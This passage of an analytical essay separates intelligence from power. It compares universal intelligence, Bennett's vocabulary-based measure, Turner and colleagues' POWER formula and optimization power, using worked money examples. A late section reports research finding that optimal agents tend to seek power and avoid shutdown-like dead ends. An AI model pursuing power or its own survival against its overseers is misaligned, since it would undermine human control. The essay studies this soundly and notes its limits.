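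Bennett's main evidence is Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI's optimality depends on the reference machine. The comparison is loose, as he partly admits, because the reference machine in Υ sets the weights of the environments and doesn't run the agent being scored. Υ scores a policy, which is the result of hardware running software. His objection therefore holds against anyone who calls a program intelligent without specifying a machine, including the commenter who said that the measure evaluates algorithms, but it is weaker against the formula itself.

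Bennett's alternative starts from the states of the environment. A statement is true in some states and false in others. A physical system, such as a particular computer, can realise only a limited set of basic statements, which Bennett calls its *vocabulary*. A task consists of inputs and the correct ways of completing them, and a policy is a statement that restricts how the system completes the inputs. The best policy is the *weakest* correct one, meaning the one with the most possible completions.

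Suppose a vocabulary has three basic statements, a, b and c, which can all be true together. The policy "a" has four completions, because b and c can each be present or absent, while the policy "a and b" has only two. If both fit the examples seen so far, Bennett prefers "a", because it rules out less.

Bennett defines intelligence as the ability to generalise from few examples. He compares policies by averaging over all the tasks that the vocabulary can express. He weights these tasks equally because, he argues, any other weighting would imply that the environment favours some goals over others. Υ, by contrast, gives simple environments more weight. Bennett also cites proofs that the weakest correct policy is the one most likely to generalise.

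Bennett doesn't mention money, but his upper bound on intelligence depends on the system's equipment. A larger vocabulary allows weaker policies, so a system with more memory or better sensors can have a higher bound. But a larger vocabulary doesn't guarantee a gain. Adding a fourth compatible statement to the example doubles the completions of "a" from four to eight without changing the policy. Bennett warns that beyond a certain point a larger vocabulary may only inflate the numbers, and that a very large one could make tasks intractable.

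Money would therefore count if it bought equipment that usefully enlarged the vocabulary. It might even count directly, since Bennett allows any set of statements to serve as a vocabulary, which could include statements about a bank balance. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) concludes that we should improve hardware and software together, as biology does, but concedes that this means searching an infinite space of possible bodies. On this approach, Fiona's muscles, notebook and rented computer could all be part of the system we assess, and someone still has to choose which to include.

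## Measuring power separately from intelligence

Universal intelligence doesn't count Ben's billion dollars, but the money is still useful to him, and a different formula can measure how useful. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which is almost how Legg and Hutter define intelligence. But Turner and colleagues apply their definition to different cases. They call money power because it is useful for many goals, and they say that a person under physical restraint has little power. Their formula, POWER, counts what an agent has but not how well it chooses.

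### The definition

The setting is a *Markov decision process*, a world with finitely many states in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. The world itself contains no rewards. A goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a number, and the agent collects the number of each state it visits. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, the discount factor. Then

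POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, R) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and V*(s, R) is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve from s when the goal is R. E averages over goals drawn from a distribution that someone has to choose. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. They multiply by (1 − γ)/γ because totals grow without limit as γ approaches 1, and this factor rescales them to the size of a single reward.

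For example, let γ be 0.9 and the current state be worth 0.6. The agent can move to one of three places, worth 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and must then stay there. The best policy moves to the third place and collects 0.6 + 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.6 + 6.3 = 6.9. Subtracting 0.6 and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.7, which is what the best of the three places is worth. POWER is the average of this figure over all the goals the agent might have.

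### What a train fare adds

Suppose Ben is at a station and will settle permanently in the next town he reaches. Without money, he can only walk to the nearest town. With money, he can also take a train to either of two others, so he has three to choose from. A goal gives each town a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

Ben's POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2, if he has no money, and the average of the best of three draws if he does. The best of three is at most x only if all three are, which has probability x³, so it exceeds x with probability 1 − x³. Adding up this probability over all x from 0 to 1 gives an average of 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. With n towns, his POWER with money is n/(n + 1).

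The money therefore adds 1/4 to Ben's POWER, though it would add nothing if no railway accepted it. The same amount would also add 1/4 to Anna's POWER, although she is better at choosing, because V* already assumes the best possible choice. More money adds less and less. A fortune that opened 999 towns would raise POWER to 0.999, so the last 996 towns together would add about as much as the two that the fare opened.

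How much power money gives an agent also depends on how hard the money is to get. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction, in one step and without fail, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For a patient agent with γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. If such an agent could always earn a fortune in one step, being rich would give it little more POWER than being poor.

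The result also depends on the distribution of goals. If the only possible goal is to live in the nearest town, Ben has as much POWER without money as with it. Turner and colleagues point out that even a dead end has the maximum POWER if ending up there is the only goal. They address this by moving the rewards between outcomes and counting how many arrangements favour each state. Suppose an agent in one state can reach only town D, while an agent in another can reach A, B or C. A goal that rewards D alone favours the first state, but moving that reward to A, B or C favours the second, so three of the four arrangements favour the second state. They prove that if a state's options include a copy of another state's options, at least as many arrangements favour it as favour the other, whatever distribution of goals we start from. This counts every arrangement equally, however, and they acknowledge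 that some may be more likely in practice than others.

### Universal intelligence and POWER compared

| | Universal intelligence | POWER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held fixed | The policy | The world and the agent's current state |
| Averaged over | All computable environments, with the rewards and starting situation of each | Goals, using the best policy for each |
| What the number describes | How well the policy does when it starts afresh in each environment | How much a perfect chooser could achieve from this state |

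Both measures average over goals, since the rewards in Legg and Hutter's environments vary too. But universal intelligence also averages over different environments, while POWER keeps the environment fixed, as the commenter who defended Legg and Hutter did when describing power. A gift of money can change Ben's POWER but not his universal intelligence. If he learns to choose better, his universal intelligence may rise, but his POWER stays the same because it is calculated as if he already chose perfectly.

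Because this formula assumes perfect choice, it gives anyone who can afford a lottery ticket the power to win, since some policy buys the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this seems wrong, and they define a second version for limited agents. It replaces the best policy for each goal with the policy the agent would actually follow, given what it knows.

They illustrate it with a world where the agent has an enormous number of actions, half leading left and half leading right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final outcome and half to another. On the right, one action leads to one outcome, another action leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. With uniform rewards, a perfect agent has a power of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so its power is 2/3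 on the left and only 1/2 on the right. The left therefore gives this agent more power.

The agent's power at the starting point also grows as it learns, even though the world stays the same. It is 1/2 while the agent acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach the three easy outcomes, and 5/6 if it somehow learns to reach all five.

At the station, money does not raise Ben's power under this second version if he picks a town without regard to his goal. His power is 1/2 whether he has one town to pick from or three. Anna always picks the best town, so having the fare raises her power from 1/2 to 3/4. The second version is probably closer to what people mean by power, but it combines means and skill in one number, as scoring from the present history did.

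### Why optimization power does not separate skill from means

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky explains the bits of optimization power as a degree of surprise, namely how improbable an outcome at least as good as the one achieved would be if nothing were steering events towards it. A commenter replied that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, and asked what distinguishes them from intelligence. (Yudkowsky addresses the commenter as "Robin", so this was presumably Robin Hanson.)

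An example confirms the objection. Suppose 1,024 houses are for sale, and Ben's policy is to buy the best one he can afford. With a billion dollars, he gets the best house, which a random choice would get with a chance of 1 in 1,024, so he achieves 10 bits. Without the money, he can afford only the worse half of the houses. Slightly more than half of all the houses are then at least as good as the one he gets, so he achieves about 1 bit. His policy is the same in both cases. If Anna gets the best house through a year of clever bargaining, she also achieves 10 bits, so we can't tell from the number whether money or bargaining produced the result.

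We could try to reduce the effect of money by comparing each buyer with someone who has the same budget and buys at random. Ben then achieves 10 bits with the money and 9 without it, because without it he picks the best of the 512 houses he can afford. This removes most of the difference. But someone has to decide which advantages the random buyer shares, which again raises the problem of where to draw the boundary between agent and world.

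The discussion under *How to measure optimisation power*, a later forum post, reaches a similar conclusion. A commenter complains that an exhaustive search gets a different score if it runs for ten years instead of ten minutes. The post's author replies that the score is well defined for a whole system, meaning the agent, its code, its hardware and the power available to it, and undefined only for an algorithm by itself. This makes optimization power usable, but the measure no longer separates an agent's skill from its equipment.

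The post also objects that the bits measure how hard an outcome is to find, not how good it is. If outcomes are worth between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99, one bit is enough to get 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. One reply defends the measure, arguing that the small gain reflects a world with little room for improvement, not a weak optimizer. Even so, POWER is a better measure of how much an agent can get, because it averages the rewards themselves.

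Yudkowsky told the commenter that he doesn't equate intelligence with raw bits in an arbitrary domain. He calls it "efficient cross-domain optimization", where "efficient" is meant to handle wealth by counting the resources used. Another commenter suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys a phone that clever engineers designed. This explains the phone quite well but explains less about a house with a sea view, because the view isn't a product of anyone's intelligence.

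### Repairing the sentence

A separate formula for power doesn't change Legg and Hutter's informal definition, which still fits both power and intelligence. Three proposals would narrow the definition, and the table shows how each treats money, charisma and factual knowledge.

| Intelligence is… | Money | Charisma | Factual knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the computational part of the ability to achieve goals | Excluded, unless it buys computation | Knowing what to say counts, looks don't | Unclear |
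| a mental ability to achieve goals | Excluded | Knowing what to say counts, looks don't | Usually counts |
| what helps to select plans as well as carry them out | Mostly excluded | Mostly excluded | Counts if it helps to choose plans |

The first, John McCarthy's definition, excludes a bank balance, but a billion dollars spent on rented computers is harder to exclude because the definition doesn't specify whose computation counts. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, suggests that he wouldn't treat more computation as more intelligence. He says that chess programs substitute large amounts of computation for understanding, and that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough to be intelligent if people had known how to program them. He cares about the mechanism, but he admits that nobody can yet say in general which computational procedures deserve to be called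 intelligent. His definition therefore excludes money well but gives little help in classifying what remains, including whether a stored list of presidents' dates belongs to the computational part at all.

Many psychologists restrict intelligence to mental abilities. Legg and Hutter quote a statement signed by 52 experts, which calls intelligence "a very general mental capability" that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning and learning from experience. This restriction agrees with ordinary usage on all three cases. But MichaelA argues in *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* that we then have to define "mental", and that listing examples such as learning and remembering is useful but not fully satisfactory.

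Factual knowledge shows the difficulty. The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, a flexible ability to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and abilities a person has acquired. Knowing the presidents' dates counts only as crystallized intelligence. The word "mental" is even less helpful for machines. Legg and Hutter point out that memory and arithmetic tasks once seemed hallmarks of human intelligence but are trivial for a computer. Someone applying this definition to a computer would have to decide whether its arithmetic is mental.

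MichaelA's proposal treats charisma like wealth, as something that mainly helps people carry out plans, not choose them. Someone who wants to reduce the risk of human extinction could do more with a billion dollars, but MichaelA thinks that becoming more knowledgeable and rational is much more likely than gaining the money to lead a person to prioritize that aim.

The proposal depends on the word "mainly". Money can also help with selection, since a rich person can pay advisers to compare plans, or try several plans and keep the best. Advice can improve a plan even if the buyer learns nothing, so this differs from MichaelA's point that money can buy an increase in intelligence. Charisma is also a mixed case. A charming negotiator who is trying to win someone over has to keep deciding what to say next, and each decision is a small choice of plan. Whether charm helps to select plans or to carry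 them out therefore depends on how finely we divide a plan into steps.

This proposal is the most useful for understanding why anyone would want to separate power from intelligence, but "mental ability" is probably the better fix for everyday use. It excludes money more clearly, and most readers would understand it without explanation. None of the three proposals is as exact as the restriction already in Legg and Hutter's formula.

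### When the difference matters

MichaelA cares about the distinction because some people mean well but have harmful plans. More intelligence may help them notice the mistake and change course, while more money or charm may "just help them drive faster down a harmful path". Suppose a foundation runs a programme that does two units of harm for every million dollars it spends. With ten million dollars it does 20 units of harm, and with twenty million it does 40. If better judgement leads it to a programme that does one unit of good per million, the original ten million does 10 units of good. (These figures are invented.)

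MichaelA recognises that the argument assumes good values. Someone who wants to do harm will do more of it with better plans, and MichaelA thinks that greater intelligence would make such cases worse, while greater benevolence would help. A high score on Legg and Hutter's measure does not show that an agent has good values, because the agent earns it by pursuing whatever the environment rewards.

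Patel thinks the distinction affects what we should expect from AI. He argues that power comes largely from the authority and trust that get many people to cooperate. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, while physicists, who are better at abstract thought, don't run the world. AI systems are becoming smarter through training on tasks such as coding, but Patel thinks success at these tasks is not strongly correlated with power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than one AI to outthink everyone.

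A reader replied that thousands of copies of one system could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and so gain collective power that no individual physicist has. The two disagree about how intelligence turns into power, and that disagreement would make little sense if the words meant the same thing.

Turner and colleagues study part of this question by using optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents. They prove that, in worlds with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most goals. In Pac-Man, for instance, staying alive is optimal for most goals because death leaves only one final state. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument to a wide range of decision procedures, including ones that aren't optimal.

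However, seeking more power isn't always optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, so it is the worse choice for most goals. They also caution that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, since real agents usually see only part of the world's state and rarely act optimally.

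In other cases, the distinction matters less. MichaelA granted that the loose wording does little harm and thinks most people won't notice what it implies. This seems right about ordinary conversation, although the person who questioned Patel did notice and used the implication to reject the definition. Failing to notice may do more harm in an argument about the future, where someone can show that a machine will be better at reasoning and then conclude, without further argument, that it will achieve its goals.

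Hanson gives a reason to ignore the distinction even there. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had warned of machines superior to us in manufacturing, scientific discovery, social charisma and other capacities. In a reply reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, he says it matters little whether our descendants' greater capacities come from intelligence or from raw physical power. He thinks people worry that those descendants could have more capacity than we do and different values. This is a fair point for someone who fears being overpowered, but it is less useful to someone who has to guess which capacities will improve first, or how to limit them.

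### Intelligence as general betterness

Hanson also argues, in *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), that a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be much the same as a comprehensive theory of "betterness", and he doubts that such a theory would add great power. If "intelligent" covers everything that helps with goals, calling one agent more intelligent than another means little more than calling it better. We would then have no particular reason to expect a single discovery to make agents more intelligent across the board, just as we don't expect one to improve tea, cars and marriages.

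One critic answered that better tea and better cars share no mechanism, whereas many kinds of intelligent behaviour might depend on the same mechanisms, so that improving them would improve performance in general. This is a claim about how minds work, which a definition can't settle. Part of Hanson's complaint doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's formula, because the formula is exact and excludes possessions. But two agents could still score equally high for entirely different reasons.

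Evidence from people gives the critic some support. Legg and Hutter report that people's performance on reasoning, spatial, language and other mental tasks is positively correlated, which the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed to a single general ability. Money seems to be less closely connected with this ability. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones's finding that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, though national IQ is strongly correlated with how well nations do. For example, Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.
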